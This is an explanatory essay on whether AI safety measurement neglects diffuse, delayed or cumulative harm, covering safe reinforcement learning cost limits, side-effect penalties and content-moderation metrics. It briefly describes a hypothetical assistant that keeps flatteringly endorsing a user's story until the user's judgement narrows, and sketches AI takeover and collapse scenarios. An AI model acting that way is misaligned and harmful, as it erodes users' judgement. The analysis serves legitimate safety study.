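# Whether safety research favours failures that are easy to count

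## What makes a failure easy or hard to count

AI safety researchers and practitioners try to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, and much of their daily work is counting. Engineers count how often a simulated robot breaks a limit, regulators count crashes, and a system with fewer failures gets a better safety score. Some critics think harm that comes in small amounts, builds up slowly or appears years later may get less research than it deserves, because it produces few events to count. Judging that criticism requires knowing what makes a failure countable.

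At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report from March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph, and cameras on the car and at the school recorded the collision. The girl fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. Five days after the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation. A table in its opening file, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), lists one crash, one injury and no fatal incidents.

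Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and contains nothing forbidden. Over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same story, and the person finds other explanations harder to consider. If this slightly narrowed the judgement of a few million people, nobody would file a report. Li and colleagues offer the single-user case as an illustration and do not claim that assistants in general have this effect.

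### Four properties of a countable failure

A *countable failure* has a clear boundary, a time, a visible trace and an agreed test for whether it happened. The Santa Monica crash has all of these. The car struck the girl once, at a known minute, on video. The test comes from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires companies to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash had one of several listed outcomes. This crash qualifies because a struck pedestrian is on the list, even though the girl did not need transport to a hospital.

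People can agree on the count and still disagree about much of what happened. Both agencies counted one crash, but the NTSB reported that the girl got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and crossed in front of it, while NHTSA reported that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Neither had settled the cause when it published. NHTSA's main question was whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, which is harder to test than whether a crash happened. A fleet could drive past that school with too little caution every morning for a month without hitting anyone, and the crash table would not show it.

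How easily a failure can be counted also depends on equipment and reporting rules, both of which can change. NHTSA warns that makers of driver-assistance systems with poor data links may learn of a crash late or never, so their figures can omit collisions that another manufacturer would record. In 2025 the agency added a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated vehicles, so a minor scrape that a company had to report in May of that year might not have counted in July.

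The assistant's case does badly on every property. No single reply is the failure, and the user's judgement doesn't become too narrow at any one moment. The provider may have a complete log of the conversation, but the log records only the words, and the harm, if there is one, lies in what the user has stopped considering. An agreed test is the hardest property to meet, because good advice is also supposed to change people's minds.

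### Diffuse, delayed and cumulative harm

Subtle, slow and widespread are separate properties of a harm, though critics of counting tend to group them together when describing the harms they think are neglected. *Diffuse harm* is spread over many people in amounts too small to identify in any one case. *Delayed harm* appears long after the act that caused it. The table sorts harms by whether they are diffuse and whether they are delayed. The Santa Monica crash is the only real event in it.

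| | Immediate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated** | A driverless car hits a child | A diagnostic model misses one patient's early tumour, and the patient falls ill two years later |
| **Diffuse** | A hiring model ranks applicants from one group slightly too low | Agreeable assistants gradually weaken many users' judgement |

*Cumulative harm* is harm that many acts produce together, even if no single act is a violation. It can occur anywhere in the table. Li and colleagues give the example of personal details that a user shares for separate tasks and that become far more revealing once someone combines them. Many acts contribute to that harm, but it falls on one person and may arrive all at once. By contrast, a single faulty update to the hiring model would do diffuse harm on the day it went live, without any accumulation.

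Li and colleagues add that the combined effect of small failures is more than their sum. Repeating a claim can make it more credible, a request can become more persuasive once trust has grown, and a later reply can repair the damage of an earlier one. Because order matters, even an accurate count of questionable replies could misjudge their overall effect.

A failure with any of these properties can sometimes still be counted or measured. The missed tumour becomes countable when a doctor makes the diagnosis and somebody goes back to the old scan. Some harms that nobody can count case by case are fairly easy to measure across a large group. In the hiring case, no rejected applicant could show that the model was the reason they didn't get the job, but an auditor with the scores of ten thousand applicants and a fair comparison group could estimate the gap quite precisely.

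### Measured less, studied less, made worse

The complaint about counting contains at least three claims, and evidence for one of them often gets used for another.

The most modest claim is that safety assessments *measure* some harms less than others. One can test this by taking a particular procedure and working out which harms it can detect. A better test is to plant a known amount of diffuse harm in a system and check whether the score changes. Because the claim is about the assessments themselves, neither test requires knowing how researchers spend their time.

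Showing that researchers neglect harms because they are hard to count requires a tally of papers, funding or staff for each kind of harm. It also requires a standard for how much study each harm deserved, since a small literature on a small problem is not neglect. Finally, it requires evidence that countability is the cause, because a harm without a metric can still have a large literature, as many topics in philosophy and sociology do. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the difficulty of studying AI's effects on society leads purely evidence-based policy "to neglect some issues simply because they are difficult to study". But they also list other reasons why the evidence is lopsided, including industry funding and companies' choices about what to disclose, and a tally of papers alone could not separate these causes.

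The boldest claim is that methods built on counts leave the other harms untouched or make them worse. Casper and colleagues give an example that supports the first possibility. Developers can fairly easily train a language model to stop making openly hostile statements about a demographic group, but models with this training still show subtler biases in the words and concepts they associate with different people. To show that the training makes these biases worse, one would have to compare the same model with and without it and find more subtle bias after it. The claim is also awkward to prove, because showing that a counting method failed to reduce a diffuse harm requires a separate measure of that harm, so each successful demonstration also shows that the harm was measurable.

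### The Trajectory Neglect Thesis

In 2026, Li and colleagues, computer scientists at Arizona State University, named a version of this complaint the *Trajectory Neglect Thesis*. It concerns "the underestimation of harms that depend on histories of AI use or deployment". They expect this when safety work prioritises vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. A *trajectory* here is the whole sequence of uses or decisions, including their timing and the changes in the people and systems involved.

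They give three reasons why such harms are hard to see: salience, attribution and measurement. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow shift in a user's confidence may leave no comparable record. Attribution is difficult because, when a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. Measurement is simpler for a test of outputs, which has a target behaviour and a repeatable way of scoring it, than for a study of users, where researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of time, and the average can hide a subgroup that does badly.

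Salience and measurement correspond roughly to the four properties of a countable failure. Attribution does not, and it may matter most. NHTSA could enter the Santa Monica crash in its table before anyone knew the cause, because everyone could see that the car had hit the child and that this was bad. With the isolated user, most of the dispute is about whether the assistant caused the change. The causal work for a trajectory like this has to come before the count, because there is nothing to enter until someone has answered that question.

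The thesis is strongest as a warning about inference. Testers who sample a system's replies and find nothing unacceptable have learned something about those replies, but not that the system is safe for months of daily use. Li and colleagues point out that this is true even of multi-turn tests if the testers label only the final answer.

The "underestimation" claim in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* is weaker as a claim about neglect, because it implies that estimates fall short of a true size, which this position paper does not try to measure. Li and colleagues argue from research on social media, where every post in a feed can be permissible while the feed as a whole stays narrow. In their view, low visibility does not make a harm less significant, but it is not evidence of harm either. They say an assessment has to name an adverse outcome and then examine how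 it relates to AI use. Some changes in users are good (they cite a study in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness), and the few longitudinal studies of chatbot users so far give mixed results.

The thesis also groups vivid catastrophes with identifiable incidents, as things that draw attention away from slow harm, but vivid catastrophes can be hard to count. An AI-triggered nuclear war is easy to picture, but it has never happened, so there are none to count. Casper and colleagues worry that a strict demand for evidence would neglect this sort of unprecedented disaster. They compare it to the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped engineers to discount warnings before the tenth. If they are right, a field that attended only to counts would neglect sudden catastrophe as well as slow harm.

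### Decisive and accumulative risk

There is a similar division in the debate on existential risk, the risk that humanity will end or decline beyond recovery. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways this could happen. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. The standard example is a machine with the goal of making paperclips that takes over the world's resources to make more of them. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

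Decisive and accumulative catastrophes differ in origin, spread and speed. A decisive catastrophe starts from one source, affects nearly every system at once and accelerates. An accumulative one starts from many AI systems that each disrupt a different part of the economy or politics, and these disruptions then reinforce one another.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have polluted public debate, household devices are insecure, surveillance is everywhere and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. An incident log from that world would contain the cyberattack and probably many of the smaller breaches before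 it, but the loss of resilience that allowed the blackouts to lead to collapse would be much harder to find there.

One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that past civilizations have collapsed without taking humanity with them. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is tightly connected, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent, and an existential catastrophe requires both. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with early-warning signals and critical thresholds, but doesn't specify what those would be. The accumulative hypothesis therefore identifies something worth measuring, but not yet a way to measure it.

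Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly. The analogy is encouraging because scientists track this harm closely, even though it is diffuse, delayed and cumulative. They measure the concentration of gases in the air, so they don't have to decide which individual emissions were violations.

### The streetlight and the body count

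The suspicion that people look where looking is easy is much older than AI. In a joke in print by the 1920s, a policeman finds a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight. The man says he lost them in the park but is looking here because the light is better. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the joke to social science methodology as "the principle of the drunkard's search". The tendency is now usually called the *streetlight effect*.

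The *McNamara fallacy* is an error in decision-making named after Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War, who relied on figures such as enemy body counts to track the war's progress. In 1971 the pollster Daniel Yankelovich described the fallacy as four successive steps. The first is to measure what is easy to measure, the second is to ignore the rest or give it an arbitrary number, the third is to presume that the rest is unimportant, and the fourth is to say that it does not exist. The first step is harmless, and a field can take it without taking the later ones, which cause most of the damage.

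4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a physicist's blog post, defends searching where the light is. It points out that scientists, unlike the drunk in the streetlight parable, build technology. The spaces they explore are too vast to search at random, so they need new ideas or new equipment before they can search the dark parts properly. On this view, work on countable failures might be how a field learns to measure the others, though only if researchers go on to extend their methods to those failures.

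Economists have tested whether existing data narrow a search. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, model agents who each choose a project in two successive rounds, with everyone seeing the first round's results before the second. In an invented example, an unexplored project is worth 0 with probability 0.6, 5 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.2, for an average of 3, and existing data reveal one project worth 5. An agent who explores in the first round gives up 2 on average (5 minus 3) for a one-in-five chance of earning 10 instead of 5 in the second, which is worth only 1. So everyone takes the known 5 twice and earns 10. With five projects, at least five agents and no data, the agents spread out, find a 10 about two times in three, and earn about 11 each on average. Taking the known 5 is still a reasonable choice for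 each agent, who would rather the others did the exploring.

In a laboratory experiment by Hoelzemann and colleagues, revealing a middling project cut the chance of finding the best one by 56% compared with no data. Revealing a poor project made no significant difference, and revealing the best one helped. They then looked at research on the genetics of 3,864 diseases. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely for diseases where scientists had found a promising but second-rate gene before 2000 than for those where the early finds were all unpromising. More competition between researchers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

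This is good evidence that a decent option whose value is known can keep researchers from finding a better one. It is only an analogy for AI safety, because these studies concern information about what a project is worth, and a harm can be easy to count without anyone knowing how much it matters. The genetics study does show how one might identify the cause. Genes that humans share with mice are cheaper to study, so scientists tended to study them earlier, and Hoelzemann and colleagues used that accident to separate the effect of early data from the other reasons a disease might see no breakthrough. A comparable study of AI safety would need a harm that became easy to count for reasons unrelated to its importance.

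## Constraint violations in safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning is a good first test of the complaint about counting, because its researchers state exactly what they count. In *reinforcement learning*, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, usually a simulated one. At each short time step, it observes the environment's state, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. An agent that learns by trial and error will try some dangerous actions during training, and the policy with the highest reward may still take them. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for speed gets no reward for steering around people.

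### Reward and cost

The usual remedy is to give the agent a second number to worry about. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), proposed that the field standardise on an older piece of mathematics, the *constrained Markov decision process*. The designer writes a *cost function*, which assigns a safety penalty to each step, and chooses a limit $d$ on the expected total. The problem is then

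$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step of an *episode*, one run of the task from start to reset. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many episodes. "Markov" means that the next state, the reward and the cost depend only on the current state and action.

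A simpler method would be to subtract the cost from the reward. Ray and colleagues object that a designer can't tell in advance how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also think safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes a system usefully safer. The limit $d$ marks that point.

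### What adds a cost

The same 2019 paper introduced Safety Gym, the benchmark from which most later ones descend. An agent controls a simulated robot (a point, a car or a four-legged "Doggo") that has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. It can incur a cost by entering a hazard (a marked circle on the floor), touching a vase or a pillar, pressing the wrong button, or bumping into a moving object called a gremlin. By default, the cost at each step is 1 if the agent did something unsafe and 0 if it didn't. In the paper's experiments, two violations in the same step still count as 1, and brushing against a vase counts the same as ramming it. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so an agent may spend an average of 2.5% of its time in violation.

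The limit changes behaviour substantially. Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, with a version that adjusts a penalty until the agent meets the limit. Across 18 environments, the constrained version had about a quarter of PPO's cost per step and about a quarter of its reward.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the benchmark on newer software and added more robots, camera input, multi-agent tasks and a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball. In some of the hand tasks, a forefinger joint can turn up to 20 degrees in either direction, and the agent receives a cost of 1 whenever the joint goes past 10 degrees, whether it reaches 11 or 20.

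*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a benchmark on which agents train up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks. It also makes more use of graded costs, which grow with the size of the violation.

| CRAX task | What adds a cost | Binary or graded | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Touching a solid hazard or entering a hazard zone | Both | 1,000 |
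| Push | As in Goal | Both | 2,000 |
| Circle | Leaving the arena or getting too close to a hazard | Both | 1,000 |
| Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit | Binary by default | 2,000 |
| Height | Rising above a height limit | Graded | 1,000 |
| Pathway | Putting a foot in a hazard zone, or falling | Graded, plus a fixed cost for a fall | 2,000 |
| Lift | Touching the floor with a restricted foot | Binary | 500 |
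| Reach | Moving the arm into a hazard | Binary | 200 |

The limit is 25 per episode in all eight tasks, so the familiar "25 per 1,000 steps" is accurate for only three of them. If each violating step counted as 1, the limit would allow violations in one step out of 8 in Reach and one out of 80 in Velocity. Tomilin and colleagues also try limits of 15 and 35, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one limit over another.

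### Equal totals, unequal harm

Suppose two policies run for twenty episodes of 1,000 steps. The first commits 25 violations in every episode. The second commits none in nineteen episodes and 500 in the twentieth. Both average 25 violations per episode, so both meet the limit, and their *cost rate* (total cost divided by total steps) is the same, 0.025.

Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate as a measure of safety during training because, they argue, equal sums of costs typically mean equal amounts of risk. That is right if each violating step does the same harm regardless of the others. If harm begins only after 100 violations in one episode, as it might with a motor that overheats, the second policy does all of it because it concentrates its violations in fewer episodes. If the harm comes from the first violation in each episode, the first policy is twenty times worse because it has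 violations in twenty times as many episodes. Ray and colleagues admit that a training run with wild swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one and be clearly less desirable.

Existing mathematical tools can distinguish the two policies. A *chance constraint* limits how often an episode's total may exceed a set level. If at most 1% of episodes may exceed 100 violations, the first policy passes and the second, at 5%, fails. Another measure, *conditional value at risk*, averages only the worst episodes. Over the worst 5%, it is 25 for the first policy and 500 for the second. Ray and colleagues mention both as possible constraints, but their experiments use the plain average. CRAX also uses the plain average in its experiments and lists not exploring other formulations among its limitations.

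This example doesn't fit the complaint about counting very well. The average hides the dramatic failure, the episode with 500 violations, while the small, regular violations count in full. A running total is a reasonable way to record cumulative harm, as long as each contribution is greater than zero.

A robot that runs at 99% of the speed limit for all 2,000 steps has a cost of zero. Graded costs also start only at the limit. In the Height task, the penalty grows with the distance above the ceiling and is zero everywhere below it. If running slightly too fast wears out a floor, the benchmark doesn't record the wear.

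The limit has a similar effect. A thousand copies of a robot that each average 24 violations per episode would all pass, though together they produce 24,000. The saturation argument is plausible for one robot but less convincing for the fleet. These benchmarks don't total violations across a fleet, so they miss harm that is spread across many robots.

Some newer algorithms do use the region below the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most penalty methods act only after a violation. Their method gives the agent a bonus for staying under the limit. The bonus levels off once the cost is well below the limit, because an agent that could always earn more by being careful might never finish the task. They aim to make training more stable, and the constraint is still an expected total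 cost below $d$.

### Counting the longest run

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a metric for differences between constraint violations that total cost does not capture. In their example, two paths through a forbidden zone have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken run of violating steps is 8 on one path and 3 on the other. They argue that a long stay in the zone is worse than a few brief visits.

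Their metric, the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), starts by dividing the longest run of violating steps in each episode by the episode's length. They keep the highest value from each batch of episodes collected between updates. They then split training into thirds and average only the worst batches in each third. A score of 0.5 means that in those batches the agent spent about half an episode in violation without a break.

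Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms on standard tasks and on a small new one, Circle2D, in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circular forbidden zone. The best safe position is at the end of a corridor cut into the far side. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO scored 0.20 on the new metric and WCSAC 0.50. They conclude that CPO explored more safely and that the cost rate alone had hidden this.

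EMCC measures something new, but it isn't enough to determine which algorithm is safer. After training, CPO's policy had an average cost of 8.28, well over the limit, while WCSAC's averaged 0.01. A third algorithm, TRPO-Lag, had the lowest EMCC late in training because it had stopped exploring and went straight through the forbidden zone in every episode. Its final policy incurred a cost of 9 in a 50-step episode, or 0.18 of the episode, close to its EMCC of 0.19. Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reading EMCC alongside the ordinary cost curve.

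The figures also come from only three training runs per algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues checked how many runs a reliable comparison needs and found that with three, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% of the average on either side. Their tasks are different, but a gap between 0.20 and 0.50 on three runs is suggestive at best.

For cumulative harm, EMCC's bigger limitation is that one safe step resets the run of unsafe steps to zero. An agent that alternates between safe and unsafe steps commits 500 violations in a 1,000-step episode, but its longest run is 1. EMCC also uses the same cost labels as before, so it doesn't measure unlabelled harms.

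### Harm that arrives late

Many versions of the constraint multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This keeps the sum finite when an episode has no fixed end and makes learning easier, but it also gives late harm much less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight halves every 69 steps, so a harm 1,000 steps away counts about 0.004% as much as an immediate one.

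Steps can be short, too. The point robot in CRAX acts every 0.008 seconds, so 1,000 steps take eight seconds.

The benchmarks differ in where they discount. Ray and colleagues score agents on undiscounted sums, while Ji and colleagues define the cost with a discount. Tomilin and colleagues train with a discount factor of 0.99 but report undiscounted sums. If an early action causes a violation 900 steps later, the violation counts fully in the final score, but only about 0.01% of its weight reaches that action during training, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

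A designer who cares about late harm can choose a discount factor closer to 1 and tighten the limit to compensate. Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) do this for a simulated nuclear plant in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*. They show that a strict enough limit on the discounted cost guarantees a high probability that the plant stays within its temperature limits for a whole episode. For an episode of 2,250 steps, their derivation requires a discount factor of at least about 0.9974.

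The sum stops at step $T$, so it omits any harm after the episode ends, whatever the discount factor. Safety Gym then shuffles the layout and starts a new episode, so damage from one episode cannot affect the robot or anyone else in the next. Ending an episode early can also lower its total cost. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward and the episode stops if it falls, Eckel and colleagues found that one algorithm had lower costs per episode than another early in training, partly because its episodes were much shorter.

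One way to account for harm after an episode ends is to add a cost at the final step. CRAX does this on a small scale in the Pathway task, where a fall ends the episode and adds a fixed cost. In principle, the final cost could include an estimate of all later harm, but someone would have to produce that estimate, which is most of the work of accounting for a harm that appears years later.

Delays within an episode are easier to handle. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) argues that limits on total cost suit systems where violations show up late, since a violation adds to the total whenever it occurs. An example is a line of automated vehicles that must keep their distance while acting on old information. The delays come from communication links and slow actuators. This is a fair defence of the total-cost limit, but it applies only if the violation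 shows up before the episode ends and discounting has not erased its contribution to the total.

### Harm that depends on history

A nuclear plant that raises and lowers its output with demand heats and cools repeatedly, and Sun and colleagues warn that the resulting cycles of stress can make components fail. Their cost function is 1 at each step when a temperature is outside its permitted range and 0 otherwise. This is a sensible proxy because it restricts how far the temperature can swing, but it doesn't record how many swings there have been, and later swings may do more damage than earlier ones.

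Suppose two plants are in the same state, with the same temperatures and flows, but one has been through ten thousand cycles and the other through ten. If an operator takes the same action in both, any cost function $c(s,a)$ must assign them the same cost, because it depends only on the state and the action. If the action is harmless in the new plant but breaks a pipe in the old one, no choice of $c$ is right for both.

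The standard solution is to include the history in the state. An engineer could add a counter $z$ for accumulated wear, increase it with every swing, and let the cost depend on $z$ as well. The problem is then Markov again and the usual algorithms apply. PPOSauté, one of the algorithms in the CRAX comparison, similarly lets the agent observe how much of its safety budget is left. It met the limit in only about 25% of the task-and-level combinations, against 96% for the ordinary constrained version of PPO. Tomilin and colleagues found it very sensitive to one of its settings, so the poor result may be due more to the tuning than to the idea.

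A counter requires the designer to know which part of the history matters. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, try to do without that knowledge. They train a recurrent neural network on recorded stretches of behaviour, each labelled safe or unsafe. The network processes a stretch one step at a time and updates a summary of what has happened so far. The policy is also given this summary. In their experiments, a policy without it could not fully comply with a constraint that depended on history.

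In later work, Low, Gong and Kumar (*TraCeS*, 2025) assume that the designer knows neither the cost function nor the limit and can only accept or reject whole runs. In their example, a car may leave its lane slowly to avoid a pothole but not at speed on a clear road, so a fixed penalty per second outside the lane would be wrong. The method learns to predict the probability that a run is still acceptable, and measures how much each step lowers it. If the probability is 0.95 after step 20 and 0.19 after step 21, step 21 gets a factor of 0.2 and most of the blame. A factor near 1 means the step changed little. Ordinary algorithms can then use these factors as a per-step cost.

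This method comes closer than anything else here to handling harm that no single step obviously caused, but it assumes that a violation is permanent, so it cannot represent the later repairs that Li and colleagues describe in conversations. The blame it assigns is also used for training and need not match the real causes. A step that often appears in acceptable runs tends to get little blame even when it contributed to a bad one.

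The evidence is also narrow. In the main tests, on 12 standard control tasks, Low and colleagues generated the labels from a hidden cost function and limit. The method recovered good behaviour from those labels, but the hidden cost it had to recover was a count. They also ran a small study with human feedback.

An agent's training can lose track of past harm even when the cost function is sound. Many safety methods keep a running penalty that rises when costs occur and fades when they stop. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the excess penalty as shrinking by some factor at each step without costs. If the factor is 0.9, about half a percent of the excess remains after 50 such steps, so a harm delayed longer than that arrives when the penalty is nearly gone. The proposed alternative puts a lasting memory of past harm in the environment. This memory changes how the environment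 responds when the same stimulus returns, while the agent's observations stay the same.

### Effects that nobody listed

In the easier constrained version of Safety Gym's Goal task, the room contains one vase, and the cost function ignores collisions with it. An agent that knocks the vase across the room in every episode gets the same safety score as one that never touches it. The designers did this on purpose and say so, but it illustrates a wider problem, because real rooms are full of objects that no designer thought to include in the cost function.

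Several researchers have tried to penalise such side effects without listing them. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The reachability of a state is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps the agent would need to get there by the best route, or the average of $\gamma^N$ if the outcome is uncertain. A state the agent can never reach again scores 0. The penalty adds up the reachability the agent has lost compared with doing nothing. Suppose the agent could have reached a particular arrangement of the room, with a vase intact, in ten steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reachability of that arrangement was 0.90. If the agent smashes the vase, the reachability falls to 0, and the agent is penalised even though nobody specified that vases should be protected.

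*Attainable utility preservation*, a method by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of the states used in relative reachability. The agent has a set of auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary, and receives a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue them compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring power that the task doesn't require.

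SafeLife, a test environment by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, measures an agent's side effects on a grid of living and dead cells based on Conway's Game of Life. Patterns on the grid grow, oscillate or die out on their own, so a change doesn't necessarily mean the agent did damage. SafeLife scores an agent by continuing to run the grid after the episode ends and comparing it with a copy in which the agent never acted. This method can detect some harm that appears after the agent has stopped, which an ordinary cost function leaves out.

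Side-effect penalties can also apply before the harm occurs. Breaking a vase removes an option, so the agent is penalised immediately, even if nobody would have wanted the vase until much later.

Their weakness is that they measure change and loss of options, not all of which is bad. Ray and colleagues make the same objection to a stricter rule, that every mistake must be reversible, because it excludes irreversible good actions along with bad ones. A penalty is less strict than a ban, but it would still penalise a surgeon for removing a tumour. All of these methods also depend on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Software can run that alternative in a grid world, but nobody can rerun six months of a person's life without the assistant they talked to.

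### Whether the criticism is fair

Researchers in this field have a good answer to much of the criticism above. The mathematics doesn't require binary costs, a discount of 0.99 or a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues call the range of constraints cost functions can express "quite vast", and link this to the reward hypothesis, the idea that reward functions can describe everything we mean by goals and purposes. They also note that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn cost functions too, and Low and Kumar take a similar approach.

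The benchmarks also did not promise to cover social harm. Safety Gym's designers based their environments on practical problems in robotics. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully integrated the human-centred concerns that matter when people and AI work together. A test of whether a robot hits pillars should not be faulted for leaving out loneliness. The approach does work for countable failures. On the running tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, adding the constraint to PPO reduced cost by 98% and reward by only 45%.

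The defence is stronger for the mathematics than for what people have built with it. Ray and colleagues open with four examples of what safe reinforcement learning should prevent. The two physical ones are injuries from robots and cars, and damage to power grids. The other two are misleading answers about medical emergencies, and recommender systems that expose users to psychologically harmful content. All 18 of their scored environments involve a robot in a cluttered space, and none includes a user.

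Whether a harm can be expressed as a constraint also depends on conditions that are hard to meet outside a simulator. The state has to contain the relevant history, the episode has to last until the harm appears, and someone has to be able to say how much each step, or at least each whole run, contributed. With some engineering, a wear counter in a power plant could meet all three conditions. Ji and colleagues also cite studies in which safe reinforcement learning made language models less toxic, which works because people can judge the toxicity of a reply by reading it. An assistant that slowly narrows a user's judgement meets none of the three conditions at present. One could require the expected total of judgement lost to stay below some $d$, and this would define a valid constrained Markov decision process, but nobody knows how to compute its cost function.

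## Removed posts and prevalence in content moderation

Li and colleagues based their argument about slow harm on research into social media, where companies already publish regular figures on harmful content. *Content moderation* means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing them, hiding them or limiting their spread. Software finds many of these posts, and human reviewers check some of its decisions. The published figures measure different aspects of this work, and a figure can improve while users are worse off.

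### Posts removed and posts found first

The simplest figure is the number of posts removed. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a rise in hate speech takedowns could mean more hate speech, more moderation or a change of policy.

Suppose users upload 10,000 rule-breaking posts in a quarter and the platform removes half of them. The next quarter, it publishes a count of 8,000 removed posts, which could reflect very different outcomes. If users again uploaded 10,000 rule-breaking posts, only 2,000 remain and the platform has improved. If they uploaded 20,000, then 12,000 remain, more than twice as many as before. The platform may also have removed 5,000 of 10,000 rule-breaking posts, as it did before, and 3,000 harmless posts by mistake.

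These cases differ in *recall*, the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform acts on, and *precision*, the share of posts it acts on that broke a rule. Recall is 80% if uploads stayed the same and 40% if they doubled. If the extra removals were mistakes, recall is still 50% but precision has fallen to 62.5%.

Platforms also publish a *proactive rate*, the share of removed posts they found before any user reported them. This matters because a user who reports a post has already seen it. But the rate covers only removed posts. If a platform hosts 1,000 rule-breaking posts, finds and removes 95 itself, and removes 5 more after reports, its proactive rate is 95% and its recall is 10%. It could raise the proactive rate further by making the report button harder to find, since fewer removals would then come from reports.

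### Prevalence

*Prevalence* is a better measure because it concerns what people actually see:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{views of rule-breaking content}}{\text{views of all content}}$$

Nobody can check every view, so Meta samples them and checks how many showed content that violated its rules, as *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* describes. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. The sample can include posts that nobody reported and no classifier caught, as well as posts that the company found too late or wrongly left up.

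Measuring the prevalence of rare violations requires large samples. If the true prevalence is 0.05%, a random sample of 100,000 views will contain about 50 violations, and the 95% confidence interval will run from roughly 0.036% to 0.064%. Sampling the views that a classifier flags at a higher rate, then correcting for the uneven sampling, reduces the number of labels needed. Wei and colleagues showed in simulations that this works for estimating recall.

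They define prevalence as the share of posts that break the rules, rather than the share of views that go to those posts. The two can differ widely. If one post in a thousand breaks the rules but attracts half of all views, prevalence is 0.1% by posts and 50% by views. Only prevalence by posts can be used to calculate recall.

A prevalence of 0.05% sounds negligible, but people see a lot of posts. For someone who sees 2,000 posts a week, the chance of meeting at least one violating post is

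$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{2000} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63%, if views are independent. They usually aren't, because recommendation systems show people more of what they have already looked at. Suppose that all the violating views go to 1% of users. Each of those users then sees about 100 violating posts a week and everyone else sees none. Prevalence is still 0.05%, but the share of people exposed has fallen from 63% to 1%, and the harm to those people may be much worse. A company could publish the distribution of exposure across users alongside the average, and this would show which situation it was in.

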